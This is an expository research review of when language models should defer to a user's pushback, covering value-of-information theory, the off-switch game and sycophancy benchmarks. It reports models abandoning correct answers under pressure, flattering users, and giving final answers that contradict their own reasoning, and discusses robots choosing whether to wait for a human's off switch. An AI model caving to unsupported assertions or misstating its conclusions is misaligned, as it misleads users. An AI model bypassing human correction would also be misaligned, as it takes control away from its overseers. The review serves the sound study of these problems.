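# Testing whether language models defer more when they are less certain

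## Why an uncertain agent should defer to someone who knows more

Users often disagree with a language model's answers. Suppose a user asks which of two painkillers is safer to take with alcohol. The model names one, and the user replies that the other is safer. Changing the answer is sensible if the user is a pharmacist and the model was close to guessing, but not if only the user is guessing, because someone may then take the wrong painkiller.

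In this research, *deference* means using another party's judgement instead of one's own to settle an answer or an action. The other party, called the *adviser*, may be a user, an expert or a second model. *Pushback* is a message that disputes the model's answer, with or without a reason or an alternative. A *switch* is any change to the model's first answer after the adviser has spoken, regardless of which answer was right. A switch from a right answer to a wrong one is a *capitulation* (some papers call it caving), and a switch from a wrong answer to a right one is a *self-correction*.

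*Sycophancy* is a narrower term for agreeing with a user because the user holds the view, regardless of what supports it. A model can often switch to its users' answers without being sycophantic, if those users are usually right and it has reason to think so. Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026), in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, describe sycophancy about facts as giving a user's assertion more weight than its evidence warrants, and they judge a switch by the support available when the model made it. By that standard, a model is not at fault for following a reliable pharmacist when she happens to be mistaken, but it is at fault for giving in to an unsupported assertion, even one that turns out to be true.

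An AI system that agrees with everything harms even careful users. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) considers someone who holds a hypothesis, asks an AI system for evidence and updates on the reply exactly as probability theory requires. If the system picks examples to fit the hypothesis, the user mistakes them for independent evidence. The update is then circular, even without wishful thinking by the user.

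Whether a model should defer depends partly on its *confidence*, the probability it assigns to its own answer being right. Researchers estimate this from the model's output probabilities, repeated samples, its own report or its internal states. Confidence is useful only to the extent that it is *calibrated*, meaning that it matches the model's accuracy. Of the answers a well-calibrated model gives with 80% confidence, 80% are right. A badly calibrated model may correctly compare its confidence with its adviser's reliability and still defer in the wrong cases, because its confidence misstates its chance of being right.

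### What a second opinion is worth

In decision theory, the *value of information* is the expected gain from learning something before deciding, compared with deciding now. Suppose a question has two options that are equally likely to be correct before anyone has looked at it. The model is right with probability $p$ and the adviser with probability $q$, both at least one half, and their errors are independent. Asking the adviser reduces the payoff by $c$, measured in the same units as a right answer.

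If the two agree, there is nothing to decide. If they disagree, the model alone is right with probability $p(1-q)$ and the adviser alone is right with probability $q(1-p)$. Switching is the better bet when the second figure is larger, and since the product $pq$ cancels from both sides, that condition is simply $q > p$. The best use of both judgements is therefore right with probability

$$pq + \max\{p(1-q),\; q(1-p)\} = \max(p, q).$$

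Alone, the model would have been right with probability $p$. Consulting the adviser is worth $\max(0,\, q-p) - c$.

Here is the same adviser, right 90% of the time, beside an unsure model and a confident one:

| Outcome | Model with $p = 0.6$ | Model with $p = 0.95$ |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 0.54 | 0.855 |
| Only the model right | 0.06 | 0.095 |
| Only the adviser right | 0.36 | 0.045 |
| Both wrong | 0.04 | 0.005 |
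| Value of consulting | $0.3 - c$ | $-c$ |

The unsure model and the adviser disagree on 42% of questions, and the adviser is right in about 86% of those disagreements, so asking is worthwhile if the penalty for asking is below 0.3. The confident model disagrees with the adviser on 14% of questions and is right in about 68% of those cases, so it does best to ignore the advice, and asking is not worth any penalty. When a user volunteers an objection, there is no penalty for asking, and the decision depends only on how $q$ compares with $p$.

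If the two parties tend to make the same mistakes, they disagree less often, but the better one is still right in more of their disagreements, so $\max(p,q)$ still holds. However, $q$ must be the adviser's accuracy on this kind of question. *Deference Done Better* (Dorst, Levinstein and colleagues, 2021) defines deferring to an expert as preferring to make any decision with the expert's opinions in place of one's own, and likens this to granting "power of attorney". It adds that most such grants are local. For example, people defer to a weather forecaster about tomorrow's rain but not about whether to throw out last weekend's bananas.

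The two-option sum is a small case of a general theorem, which I. J. Good published in 1967. As Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, recounts, Frank Ramsey had the result in an unpublished note and Hosiasson argued along similar lines in 1931. Skyrms, in *The Value of Knowledge*, gives the proof in a few lines. Deciding now means picking one act and adding up its prospects over everything the evidence might turn out to be. Deciding later means picking the best act for each possible piece of evidence and then adding:

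$$\sum_k \max_j g(k,j) \;\ge\; \max_j \sum_k g(k,j).$$

Here $k$ runs over the adviser's possible answers, $j$ runs over the model's possible actions afterwards, and $g(k,j)$ is the expected payoff of action $j$ after answer $k$, multiplied by the probability of $k$. In the 0.6 case, always keeping the first answer yields $0.54 + 0.06 = 0.6$, and always taking the other option yields $0.04 + 0.36 = 0.4$. Keeping the first answer when the adviser agrees and switching when the adviser objects yields $0.54 + 0.36 = 0.9$. Free information never lowers the expected payoff, and it raises the payoff whenever it might change the choice.

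Skyrms points out that the proof assumes an inquiry does not change what it investigates. His counterexample is a film scene in which Costello, told to keep a match dry, lights it to make sure. The agent must also be certain that it will update correctly on what it learns and then choose the best act. A language model has no such guarantee, and one that handles advice badly can do worse after hearing it.

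Kawada and Kellis (2026), in *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models*, work out when that happens. Let $G$ be a model's accuracy with no suggestion in front of it, $P^+$ its accuracy after a correct suggestion and $P^-$ its accuracy after a wrong one. If correct suggestions help it more than wrong ones do, consulting a source of reliability $r$ improves on working alone exactly when

$$r > \frac{G - P^-}{P^+ - P^-}.$$

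In an invented example, a weak model has $G = 0.6$, $P^+ = 0.9$ and $P^- = 0.3$. Its threshold is 0.5, and a source that is right 80% of the time raises its accuracy from 0.6 to 0.78. A strong model with $G = 0.9$, $P^+ = 0.95$ and $P^- = 0.35$ has a threshold of about 0.92, and the same source lowers its accuracy to 0.83. The strong model would have stayed at 0.9 if it had ignored the advice. Kawada and Kellis conclude that no rule based only on the source can be best when the source clears the threshold at one level of model competence and misses it at another.

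An engineering experiment supports both halves of the comparison, although its designers, not the model, set the rule for deferring. *System Switch* (2026) took small, fast models that pick commands in a game and handed their least confident decisions to a slower reasoning model, Qwen3.6. For one of the fast models, passing on the least confident 30% raised accuracy from 0.56 to 0.75. The slow model alone scored 0.69, but the interval around 0.75 runs from 0.63 to 0.82, so the combination may not have beaten it. A firmer result is that choosing which decisions to pass on by confidence beat choosing at random only for models whose confidence helped predict their errors. Handing decisions to a weaker adviser never improved a well-trained fast model's accuracy.

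The formula $\max(p,q)$ also limits how much deferring can help, because it assumes that $p$ is fixed and that the parties exchange only answers. If $p$ varies between questions, the model can gain more by deferring selectively. Suppose a model has a 0.6 probability of being right on half its answers and 0.95 on the other half, while its adviser always has a 0.9 probability. The model's average accuracy is 0.775, but if it defers on the first half and keeps its own answers on the second, the average rises to 0.925, which is better than either party alone. Human pairs do something similar. *How trait confidence and communication shape dyadic decision outcomes and confidence matching* reviews work by Bahrami and colleagues, who found that two people judging images together beat individuals because they used confidence as a cue to who was right. Later studies by Koriat found that pairs did worse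 than individuals when confidence was misleading.

Combining what both parties know can work even better than choosing between their answers. *To Ask or Not to Ask* (2025) builds an artificial task with four classes in which the machine sees one feature and the human expert sees the other. An oracle that chose the correct answer whenever either of them had it still made mistakes. Only a method that combined both signals classified everything correctly. A user who explains an objection shares some of their evidence, which is more useful than the objection alone.

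With more than two parties, less accurate judges can together outweigh a more accurate one. Shapley and Grofman show in *Optimizing group judgmental accuracy* that, for independent judges on an evenly balanced two-option question, the best rule weights each judge by $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$, where $p$ is the judge's probability of being right. With two judges, the one with the higher weight always prevails, which matches the rule $q > p$. A model at 0.95 has a weight of about 2.9 and each adviser at 0.9 has about 2.2, so the model should keep its answer when one such adviser disagrees but defer when two agree on the other option.

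### The off-switch game

The same reasoning appears in work on AI safety, where an agent must choose an action and is uncertain about what a person wants rather than about a matter of fact. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) describes a robot considering an action that is worth $U$ to a human. The robot's goal is to benefit the human, but it does not know $U$. The human knows $U$ but cannot write it down as a rule. The robot can act at once, which yields $U$; switch itself off, which yields 0; or announce the action and wait for the human to allow it or press the off switch.

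A rational human allows the action when $U$ is positive and stops it when $U$ is negative. The robot that waits therefore collects the good outcomes and escapes the bad ones. Its incentive to wait, over the better of its other two moves, is

$$\Delta = \mathbb{E}[\max(U, 0)] - \max(\mathbb{E}[U],\, 0),$$

which is never negative, and is positive whenever the robot thinks both signs of $U$ possible. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that this is the value-of-information theorem again, with the human's decision as the evidence.

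If a robot's action is worth $+10$ with probability 0.6 and $-10$ otherwise, acting at once yields $6 - 4 = 2$ on average. Waiting for a human's decision yields 6, because the human blocks every bad case. If the probability of a good outcome rises to 0.95, acting yields 9 and waiting yields 9.5. The more confident robot still does better to wait, but the benefit of waiting falls from 4 to 0.5.

When the margin is that small, even a low rate of human error can make waiting worse than acting. Let $b$ be the probability that the action is bad, and let $e$ be the rate at which the human makes the wrong call, whether the action is good or bad. Waiting now yields $10(1-b)(1-e) - 10be = 10(1-b-e)$. Acting yields $10(1-2b)$, so waiting is better only if $e < b$.

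| Chance the action is good | Act at once | Wait, human never errs | Wait, human errs 10% of the time | Waiting pays if the error rate is below |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 2 | 6 | 5 | 0.4 |
| 0.95 | 9 | 9.5 | 8.5 | 0.05 |

If $p = 1-b$ and $q = 1-e$, the condition $e < b$ becomes $q > p$. A human who errs one time in ten corresponds to the adviser in the earlier example, who is right 90% of the time, and the conclusions are the same.

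They match because the gain and the loss are the same size. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game* (Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues, 2017) drops that assumption and allows any belief about $U$ and any pattern of human error. In this analysis, the robot should act at once when the benefit it expects to lose through wrongful vetoes exceeds the harm it expects the human to prevent. (One term in the printed theorem uses the probability that the human is right, but it should use the probability that the human errs, as the proof does.) High stakes can then justify waiting even when the robot is confident. If the bad outcome in the 0.95 case is a loss of 100 instead of 10, acting has an expected value of 4.5, and waiting is better as long as the human errs less than about 34% of the time. A model that is 95% sure still has good reason to check with a rather unreliable person before it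 deletes a database.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues themselves modelled human error more smoothly, with a human who rarely goes wrong when much is at stake and often when little is. For a robot whose belief about $U$ follows a bell curve with mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$, they obtain

$$\Delta = \sigma^2\, \mathbb{E}[\dot{\pi}] - |\mu| \Pr(C).$$

$\dot{\pi}$ measures how much more readily the human permits an action as its value rises, and $C$ is the event that the human overrules the robot's best guess. The first term grows with the robot's uncertainty, but only if the human's choices track the action's value. The second is what the robot would lose if the override came at random. The paper's example of when deferring is foolish is an autonomous car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool. The car should not offer the toddler an off switch, because it knows well enough what it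 is supposed to do and the toddler can't judge the driving.

A robot with no idea what the human wants can't propose anything worth approving, so making it as unsure as possible doesn't solve the problem. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues conclude that an overconfident agent will be hard to correct and an underconfident one will be ineffective, which makes calibration important.

*Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) proves that always obeying is the best policy only when the human is perfectly rational. Otherwise, a robot does better on average if it infers the person's preferences from a series of orders and acts on its best estimate. For example, a self-driving car should yield to an owner who takes the wheel because the car is going too fast in snow, but not to a child who turns on manual mode by accident. However, the proof assumes that the robot has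 the right model of the human. A robot whose model leaves out something people care about may do worse than one that simply obeys, so Milli and colleagues recommend erring towards obedience for now.

### Telling reasoned deference from its rivals

A model that switches to a good adviser's answer when it is unsure has acted correctly under the theory, but this is weak evidence that it compared its own confidence with the adviser's reliability. It would also switch if it gave way to anyone who objected, or if it deferred to any adviser who sounded reliable, regardless of its own confidence. The second habit is plausible, because Shapira and colleagues found that two OpenAI models (the Terra and Luna versions of GPT-5.6) and two Anthropic models (Sonnet 5 and Opus 5) adopted false claims more often when the source's stated accuracy was higher.

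The last alternative explanation is that a model near 60% confidence may give a different answer when asked again, without deferring to anyone. *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism* (2025) measured this with a baseline in which the model answered a second time, received no new information and could not see its first answer. Any change there comes from random sampling and small differences in wording. Without such a baseline, an experimenter can mistake these changes for deference.

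Varying the model's confidence and the adviser's accuracy in the same experiment can separate the four accounts. The table shows how the model would respond under each account when the adviser disputes its answer to a two-option question.

| | $p=0.6$, $q=0.5$ | $p=0.6$, $q=0.8$ | $p=0.9$, $q=0.5$ | $p=0.9$, $q=0.8$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value of information | keep | **switch** | keep | keep |
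| Indiscriminate agreement | switch | switch | switch | switch |
| Following authority | keep | switch | keep | switch |
| Unstable answers | switch | switch | keep | keep |

All four accounts agree on the second column, so an experiment that only pairs unsure models with good advisers can't distinguish them. Following authority gives the wrong result in the last column, where the adviser is good but the model is better. Unstable answers give the wrong result in the first, where the objection comes from someone no more accurate than a coin flip. These errors reduce accuracy. Suppose a model has a 0.6 chance of being right on half its questions and a 0.9 chance on the other half, while its adviser has a 0.8 chance on every question. The model's expected accuracy is 0.75 if it never defers, 0.8 if it always defers, and 0.85 if it defers only when unsure.

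The test is therefore whether the effect of improving the adviser depends on the model's confidence, which statisticians call an interaction. Improving the adviser from 0.5 to 0.8 should change an unsure model's answer but not a confident one's. Under each of the rival habits, the improvement has the same effect, or none, at both levels of confidence.

The overall amount of switching is a poor measure of how well a model reasons about when to defer. *BASIL* (2025), which measures sycophancy against the belief that probability theory would require, found that when models had updated too little on the evidence, sycophancy usually brought them closer to the correct belief by making them update more. The two errors partly cancelled, without any improvement in the models' reasoning.

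The number of options also matters. An adviser who is right half the time is no better than chance on a two-option question but well above chance on a four-option one. Suppose a model answering a four-option question gives 0.6 to its first choice and 0.4 to its second. An adviser with accuracy 0.5, whose errors fall evenly on the other options, names the second choice. Kawada and Kellis's formula for a rational receiver then gives odds of two to one in favour of the adviser's answer, so the model should switch even though $q$ is below $p$. An experimenter who applied the two-option table to a four-option exam would wrongly mark that switch as an error.

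Real models will probably switch in only some of the cases in each column, because their answers involve chance, confidence is a noisy measurement, and a model may discount the accuracy figure in its prompt. One natural possibility is that a model switches at a rate equal to the probability that the adviser is right, given that the two disagree. Its switch rates across the four columns would then be 40%, 73%, 10% and 31%. The better adviser raises the rate by 33 percentage points when the model is unsure and by 21 when it is sure, which is still an interaction but a much weaker one than in the table.

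The interaction between the agent's confidence and the adviser's accuracy disappears on another common scale, log-odds. The log-odds that the adviser is right in a disagreement equal $\log\frac{q}{1-q} - \log\frac{p}{1-p}$, so a better adviser adds the same amount at every level of confidence, and a statistical model fitted to log-odds would show no interaction even for an agent that weighs the evidence perfectly. A language model with two separate habits, deferring to authority and changing its answer when unsure, could also show additive effects on that scale, but it would probably give the wrong relative weight to the two accuracies. An agent that compares them should be indifferent between its own answer and the adviser's when they are equal, whether both are 0.6 or both are 0.9.

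## How experiments measure deference

Most experiments on deference use a two-turn conversation. The researcher asks a question with a known answer and records the model's reply. The researcher then disputes the reply in a scripted user message and records the model's final answer. Each of the two answers can be right or wrong, which gives four possible outcomes.

| First answer | Final answer right | Final answer wrong |
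|---|---|---|
| Right | Right answer kept | Right answer abandoned (capitulation) |
| Wrong | Wrong answer repaired (self-correction) | Wrong answer kept |

With more than two options, a model can also switch from one wrong answer to another. These switches belong in the last cell because they leave accuracy unchanged. The protocol measures only switching, so testing whether a model asks for help requires a different design.

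The *capitulation rate* is the share of right first answers that the model abandons, and the *self-correction rate* is the share of wrong first answers that it corrects. Many studies report only the capitulation rate, which can't distinguish a sycophantic model from one that updates sensibly. In the earlier two-option example, the adviser is right 80% of the time. The ideal agent defers on the half of the questions where its own chance of being right is 0.6, and keeps its answer on the half where that chance is 0.9. Of the right answers that the adviser disputes, 40% fall in the unsure half, so the ideal agent abandons 40% of them. A model that ignored its confidence and switched on a random 40% of disputed answers would have the same capitulation rate. But it would correct only 40% of the wrong answers that the adviser disputes, while the ideal agent corrects 80%, so its accuracy would be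 0.77 compared with the ideal agent's 0.85.

A capitulation rate of zero doesn't prove good judgement, because a model that never changes its answer would also score zero. *Resist and Update* (Yang and Yeung, 2026) describes models that give in to a confident user but also fail to revise their answers when given real evidence.

A script that disputes every answer complicates the comparison with theory, because its objections carry no information about whether an answer was right. A model that is right 70% of the time then faces a user whose objections are justified 30% of the time. If the model had this information, an objection would be at most a reason to check its work. But the model doesn't have it, and real users presumably object more often to wrong answers than to right ones, so some of the switching that these experiments count as failure might be reasonable in an ordinary conversation.

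### Reply length and the break-even rule

*Room to Reconsider* (Lee, 2026) measured both rates in four small open models: Qwen3 with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters, and OLMo-2 with 7 billion. The four-option questions came from MMLU, a broad exam of academic and professional knowledge, and ARC-Challenge, which contains school science questions. The model first answered with a letter, without reasoning. The user then replied, "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?", and the model could respond freely in up to 96, 256 or 1,024 tokens (words or pieces of words).

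To score the final answer, Lee added "Final answer: (" after the reply and took the letter to which the model assigned the highest probability. In pilot runs, extracting a letter from the text had often picked up options that the model only mentioned while reasoning.

The table gives Lee's results in per cent, with changes in percentage points. The last column gives the first-answer accuracy below which pushback helps, calculated from the two rates as explained later.

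| Model and exam | Reply limit | First-answer accuracy | Capitulation | Self-correction | Change in accuracy | Break-even accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B, MMLU | 96 | 54.0 | 3.9 | 3.3 | −0.6 | 45.8 |
| Qwen3-4B, MMLU | 96 | 65.8 | 8.4 | 12.3 | −1.3 | 59.4 |
| Qwen3-4B, MMLU | 1,024 | 66.0 | 13.6 | 43.2 | +5.7 | 76.1 |
| Qwen3-8B, MMLU | 96 | 70.2 | 13.0 | 21.8 | −2.6 | 62.6 |
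| Qwen3-8B, MMLU | 1,024 | 70.5 | 12.6 | 43.1 | +3.8 | 77.4 |
| Qwen3-4B, ARC | 96 | 85.9 | 3.6 | 21.3 | −0.1 | 85.5 |
| Qwen3-4B, ARC | 1,024 | 85.9 | 3.6 | 49.6 | +3.9 | 93.2 |
| OLMo-2-7B, MMLU | 256 | 59.0 | 16.9 | 27.3 | +1.2 | 61.8 |
| OLMo-2-7B, MMLU | 1,024 | 59.0 | 19.7 | 33.7 | +2.2 | 63.1 |
| OLMo-2-7B, ARC | 1,024 | 76.6 | 12.8 | 36.8 | −1.2 | 74.2 |

With 96-token replies, only the 8B model's loss is statistically significant. With 1,024 tokens, all three Qwen gains are significant. The OLMo-2 changes are not significant at either length.

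Longer replies mostly increased self-correction. On ARC, Qwen3-4B abandoned 3.6% of its right answers at both reply-length limits, but its self-correction rate more than doubled at the higher one. On MMLU, its capitulation rate also rose, but by much less than its self-correction rate. Short replies can also make a model look immune to pressure. When Lee forced OLMo-2 to answer immediately after the objection, the model never changed an answer, but with full replies it abandoned almost a fifth of its right answers on MMLU.

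Whether pushback helps overall depends on how many right answers there are to lose. Let $a$ be the accuracy of the first answers, $k$ the capitulation rate and $c$ the self-correction rate. Pushback repairs a share $(1-a)c$ of all answers and spoils a share $ak$, so accuracy changes by

$$\Delta = (1-a)c - ak = c - a(c+k).$$

This is positive exactly when

$$a < \frac{c}{c+k}.$$

Qwen3-4B got 660 of 1,000 MMLU questions right in the run with 1,024-token replies. After the objection, it abandoned 13.6% of those right answers (about 90) and repaired 43.2% of the 340 wrong ones (about 147), for a net gain of 57 questions, or 5.7 points. Its break-even accuracy, the starting accuracy at which losses and gains would cancel out, was $43.2/(43.2+13.6)$, or 76.1%, well above its actual starting accuracy of 66%. With 96-token replies, it abandoned about 55 right answers and repaired 42 wrong ones.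 Its break-even accuracy in that run was 59.4%, below its starting accuracy of 65.8%.

A strong model can lose accuracy even if it corrects a much larger share of its wrong answers than it abandons of its right ones, because it has few wrong answers to correct. Chang (2026), in *Diagnosing and Mitigating Sycophancy and Skepticism in LLM Causal Judgment*, challenged models over several turns about 304 cases of causal reasoning. GPT-5.2 corrected 64.9% of its wrong answers and abandoned 12.7% of its right ones. At those rates, a model that starts above 83.6% accuracy will lose accuracy, and GPT-5.2 started at 87.8% and lost 3.3 points. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a much older model, corrected all of its roughly ten wrong answers but abandoned three quarters of its right ones, so its accuracy fell from 96.7% to 27.3%.

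The rule accounts for measured results but can't forecast results on new questions, because $c$ and $k$ change with the questions. If Qwen3-4B had had the same rates on ARC as on MMLU, it would have lost 5.6 points from its first-answer accuracy of 85.9% on ARC. Instead it gained 3.9 points, because it kept right answers much more often on ARC, the easier exam.

Extra reasoning could explain some or all of Lee's gains. The model gave its first answer without reasoning and its final answer after up to 1,024 tokens of reasoning. Reasoning after a neutral request to think again might have corrected the same answers. Lee did not test this, so it is unclear how much of the 5.7-point gain comes from the objection.

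### When the user proposes an answer

Asking "Are you sure?" gives a model nothing to evaluate except its own work. If the user proposes an answer, researchers can also test whether the model accepts correct suggestions while resisting incorrect ones, an ability that Sinha (2026), in *SycoBench-600*, calls *correction selectivity*. The benchmark has 600 multiple-choice items, built from 272 distinct questions in eight subject areas and three levels of difficulty. It applies three kinds of pressure (doubt, an appeal to authority and an explicit wrong suggestion), each in three wordings. Sinha tested seven widely used assistants and found that a model's willingness to update does not by itself imply selectivity. For example, a model could update readily by accepting every suggestion, including the wrong ones.

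Seo, Atanasova and Augenstein (2026), in *Claim Framing as a Driver of LLM Sycophancy*, asked 14 open models roughly 42,000 factual questions, each with no opinion from the user, with a correct opinion and with an incorrect one. This let them sort every result by whether the model was right on its own and whether the user was right. Larger models abandoned right answers less often after an incorrect opinion, and in most model families they also made better use of correct opinions. They were no better at finding the right answer when both their original answer and the user's opinion were wrong, which is a demanding test because nothing in the prompt points to the right answer.

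*SycEval* (Fanous, Goldberg and colleagues, 2025), an earlier benchmark, counts switches in both directions but is harder to interpret. It tested ChatGPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, all since superseded, on mathematics and medical questions. It calls a switch to a right answer *progressive* sycophancy and a switch to a wrong one *regressive* sycophancy. Progressive switches made up 43.5% of cases and regressive ones 14.7%, so most of the headline 58% rate of sycophantic behaviour consists of switches to right answers.

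These percentages are shares of all cases, whereas Lee's rates are calculated separately for right and wrong first answers. On SycEval's scale, Qwen3-4B's self-correction rate of 43.2% becomes 14.7% and its capitulation rate of 13.6% becomes 9.0%. Since the SycEval user always argues against the first answer, a high progressive share may mean only that a model made many mistakes and then gave in every time. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026), which follows sycophancy through the stages of training, scores only the regressive switches. This doesn't solve the problem, because the score can't show whether a model became more discerning or more stubborn.

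The wording of the objection also matters. SycEval reported more sycophancy when the user objected before the model had answered than after it. *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (Gupta, Jindal and colleagues, 2026) points out that at the two mildest levels of pressure, only the early objection named an alternative answer. In its tests on three small open models, naming an answer raised the rate at which models adopted the user's answer by 14 to 50 percentage points. When both the early and late objections named an answer, the effect of timing reversed in three of five comparisons.

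Larger models are also sensitive to this difference. Huang and Zhang (2026), in *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, tested recent models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google on 240 short moral scenarios, comparing users who asserted the opposite verdict with users who only questioned the model's. How far a model moved under one kind of pressure was almost unrelated to how far it moved under the other. GPT-5-mini's switch rate rose by 38 points when the user stated an opposing opinion fairly confidently but by only 5 when the user mildly disputed the answer. For Claude Haiku 4.5, the figures were 13 and 22. A ranking of models based on "Are you sure?" may therefore not hold when users state their own answer.

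### Giving up right answers more readily than wrong ones

If models are more confident when they are right, and keep the answers they are confident in, they should abandon wrong answers more often than right ones. *Good Arguments Against the People Pleasers* (2026) reports this pattern on questions with objective answers. A medical study found the opposite in most of the models it tested.

Kim, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *The Doctor Will Agree With You Now*, tested ten models with four rounds of increasingly forceful pushback, from mild confusion to open scepticism about AI. One of their two datasets, PubMedQA, has 1,000 biomedical research questions that models answer with yes, no or maybe. By the fourth round, the OpenAI models had abandoned 88% to 98% of their right answers but only 68% to 87% of their wrong ones. GPT-5 had the widest gap, abandoning 88.4% of its right answers and 68.4%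 of its wrong ones. Of the ten models, only Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave up wrong answers more readily than right ones.

Kim and colleagues interpret the asymmetry as badly miscalibrated confidence. But they noticed that the OpenAI models tended to choose "maybe" and stick to it. "Maybe" is hard to argue against, and it is wrong whenever the correct answer is yes or no. If many of the wrong answers were "maybe", hedging could produce the asymmetry even if the models were not especially confident in their errors. Comparing the switch rates for "yes", "no" and "maybe" answers separately would test this.

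The medical figures also can't go into the break-even formula, because Kim and colleagues counted any change of answer. A switch from a wrong "yes" to a wrong "maybe" therefore counts as much as a correction. They treated an answer as abandoned from its first change, even if the model later returned to it.

This study's comparisons between model families are even less reliable. On open-ended diagnostic cases, the Gemini models kept more than 80% of their first diagnoses through all four rounds, while Claude Haiku 4.5 kept under 5%. But the study capped the Claude models' replies at 300 tokens with extended reasoning off, and left the other companies' models at their default lengths. Given Lee's results, that difference could have affected how often the models switched. The rates also depended on the grader. When Gemini 2.5 Pro replaced OpenAI's o4-mini as grader for a sample of the diagnoses,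 it found fewer changes in every model, though the ranking of the families stayed the same.

### Separating deference from other changes

Huang and Zhang measure how often a model changes its answer without any objection by replaying the same conversation with the user's objection deleted and the request for a final answer left in. They subtract the switch rate in this control from the rate after an objection. Claude Haiku 4.5 changed up to 26% of its answers in the control. If a model with a 26% control rate switched on 30% of questions after an objection, the objection would account for only four percentage points. Huang and Zhang compared 14 earlier instruments with their own and found that none had this full control, and that SycEval and SycoBench-600 had no equivalent at all.

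Unstable answers can look like good judgement. Suppose a model answers a two-option question correctly 80% of the time and, when asked again, draws a fresh answer with the same odds. Even without pushback, it will abandon 20% of its right answers and correct 80% of its wrong ones, although the second draw doesn't depend on whether the first answer was right. Its expected accuracy stays at 80%, because the gain of $0.2 \times 0.8$ cancels the loss of $0.8 \times 0.2$. The net change in accuracy is therefore a safer measure than either rate when answers are unstable, though it still mixes the effect of an objection with the effect of extra reasoning.

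Real models usually change their answers less often than they would if they answered afresh, because the first answer is still in the conversation and anchors the second. The re-asking baseline in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism* hid the first answer, so it measured how often answers change without this anchor. Leaving the first answer visible when re-asking, as Huang and Zhang do, isolates the effect of the objection.

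An easier remedy is to discard questions with unstable answers before the test begins. *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026) keeps only multiple-choice questions that a model answers correctly both before and after the options are swapped. This makes it more likely that a later change of answer is due to the user. But it also removes many of the questions on which the model is unsure, where deferring would make sense.

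Graders can also mistake a polite reply for a changed answer. Lee recorded replies that opened with a concession, such as "You're right" or an apology, but kept a correct answer. OLMo-2 did this at rates of 80% to 87%, while the Qwen models almost never did. A grader that looked for apologies would have concluded that OLMo-2 gave in nearly all the time, when it abandoned only 13% to 20% of its right answers. Kim and colleagues found flattering phrases in the replies of every model, including those that seldom changed their diagnosis. They suggest that the text after the phrase is more informative. The Gemini models tended to acknowledge the user's concern and then defend their answer, while the Claude models tended to build on the concern and give up their answer.

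Reasoning models write out their working before they answer, and the two can disagree. *The Chain Holds, the Answer Folds* (Li, Krishnan and Padman, 2026) put Qwen3-32B through eight rounds of pushback and examined the first round in which a right answer turned wrong. In one case, a user asked "Are you sure?" about where tonsillar tissue is found. The model went through the options again in its reasoning and concluded that the answer was C, its original and correct choice, but then answered D.

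On 700 general-knowledge questions, the reasoning still reached the right conclusion in 34 of 67 such changes, compared with 23 of 179 when the model's reasoning mode was off. Li and colleagues used a language model to judge what each piece of reasoning concluded. GPT-4o acted as a second judge on 100 sampled cases of right reasoning with a wrong answer. It agreed on 86, declined to decide on 13 and disagreed on one.

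Turning reasoning on increased the number of mismatches from 23 to 34 and cut the other changes, which were ordinary failures, from 156 to 33. The mismatches' share of all changes rose from 13% to 51%, mainly because of that cut. These counts support a weaker claim than Li and colleagues' conclusion that a separate reasoning stage creates the mismatch. The pattern is also less certain outside Qwen3. OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B had a similar share on a harder exam, but with only 17 changes in total.

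These mismatches matter for the theory because a model whose reasoning still supports C has not concluded that the user is more likely to be right. An experiment that records only the final letter would group it with a model that weighed the objection and changed its mind. Li and colleagues tried having the model rewrite its answer to fit its own conclusion, but accuracy fell by 2.6 points on the general-knowledge questions. They attribute the drop to the user's wrong option also appearing in the reasoning by then.

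The method of reading the final answer can also change the result. Li and colleagues checked which letter Qwen3-32B gave the highest probability immediately after its reasoning. In 84% of the mismatches, that letter was correct, but the model then wrote a wrong one. Lee's scoring method similarly takes the most probable letter, so it could count a correct answer as kept even when the model's written reply gives a wrong one. This discrepancy is probably small in Lee's data, because the Qwen3 models ran with their reasoning mode off.

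## How experiments measure a model's own uncertainty

The rule for deferring compares the model's chance of being right, $p$, with the adviser's, $q$. An experimenter can set $q$ by writing it into the prompt but has to estimate $p$. Output probabilities, repeated samples, the model's stated confidence and its internal states often give different estimates, so a finding that models defer more when they are less certain may depend on how $p$ was estimated.

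Whether a model defers more when it is less confident is a separate question from whether its confidence matches its accuracy. Better calibration would help a model that acts on misleading confidence, but not one whose confidence is already accurate and doesn't affect how it responds when a user objects.

### Calibration and discrimination

The usual measure of calibration is *expected calibration error* (ECE). Researchers sort $N$ answers into $M$ bins by confidence, find the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and average the gaps, weighting each by the number of answers $n_m$ in its bin:

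$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{n_m}{N}\,\bigl|\mathrm{acc}_m - \mathrm{conf}_m\bigr|.$$

If a model gets 70 of 100 answers right at 90% confidence and 60 of another 100 right at 60% confidence, its ECE is $0.5 \times 0.2 + 0.5 \times 0 = 0.1$. The result depends on the bins, because opposite errors within a bin cancel. If a model gets 91 of 100 answers right at 81% confidence and 79 of another 100 right at 89% confidence, its ECE is zero when the two groups share a bin and 0.1 when they don't.

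Calibration doesn't guarantee *discrimination*, which means higher confidence in right answers than in wrong ones. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) calls this *sensitivity*. The usual measure is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, counting ties as half. A score of 1 means perfect separation, 0.5 means confidence is no better than chance at telling right answers from wrong ones, and a score below 0.5 means wrong answers tend to have higher confidence. In *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026), a narrow test of guessing authors' ages, stated confidence was unrelated or negatively related to correctness in five of six models.

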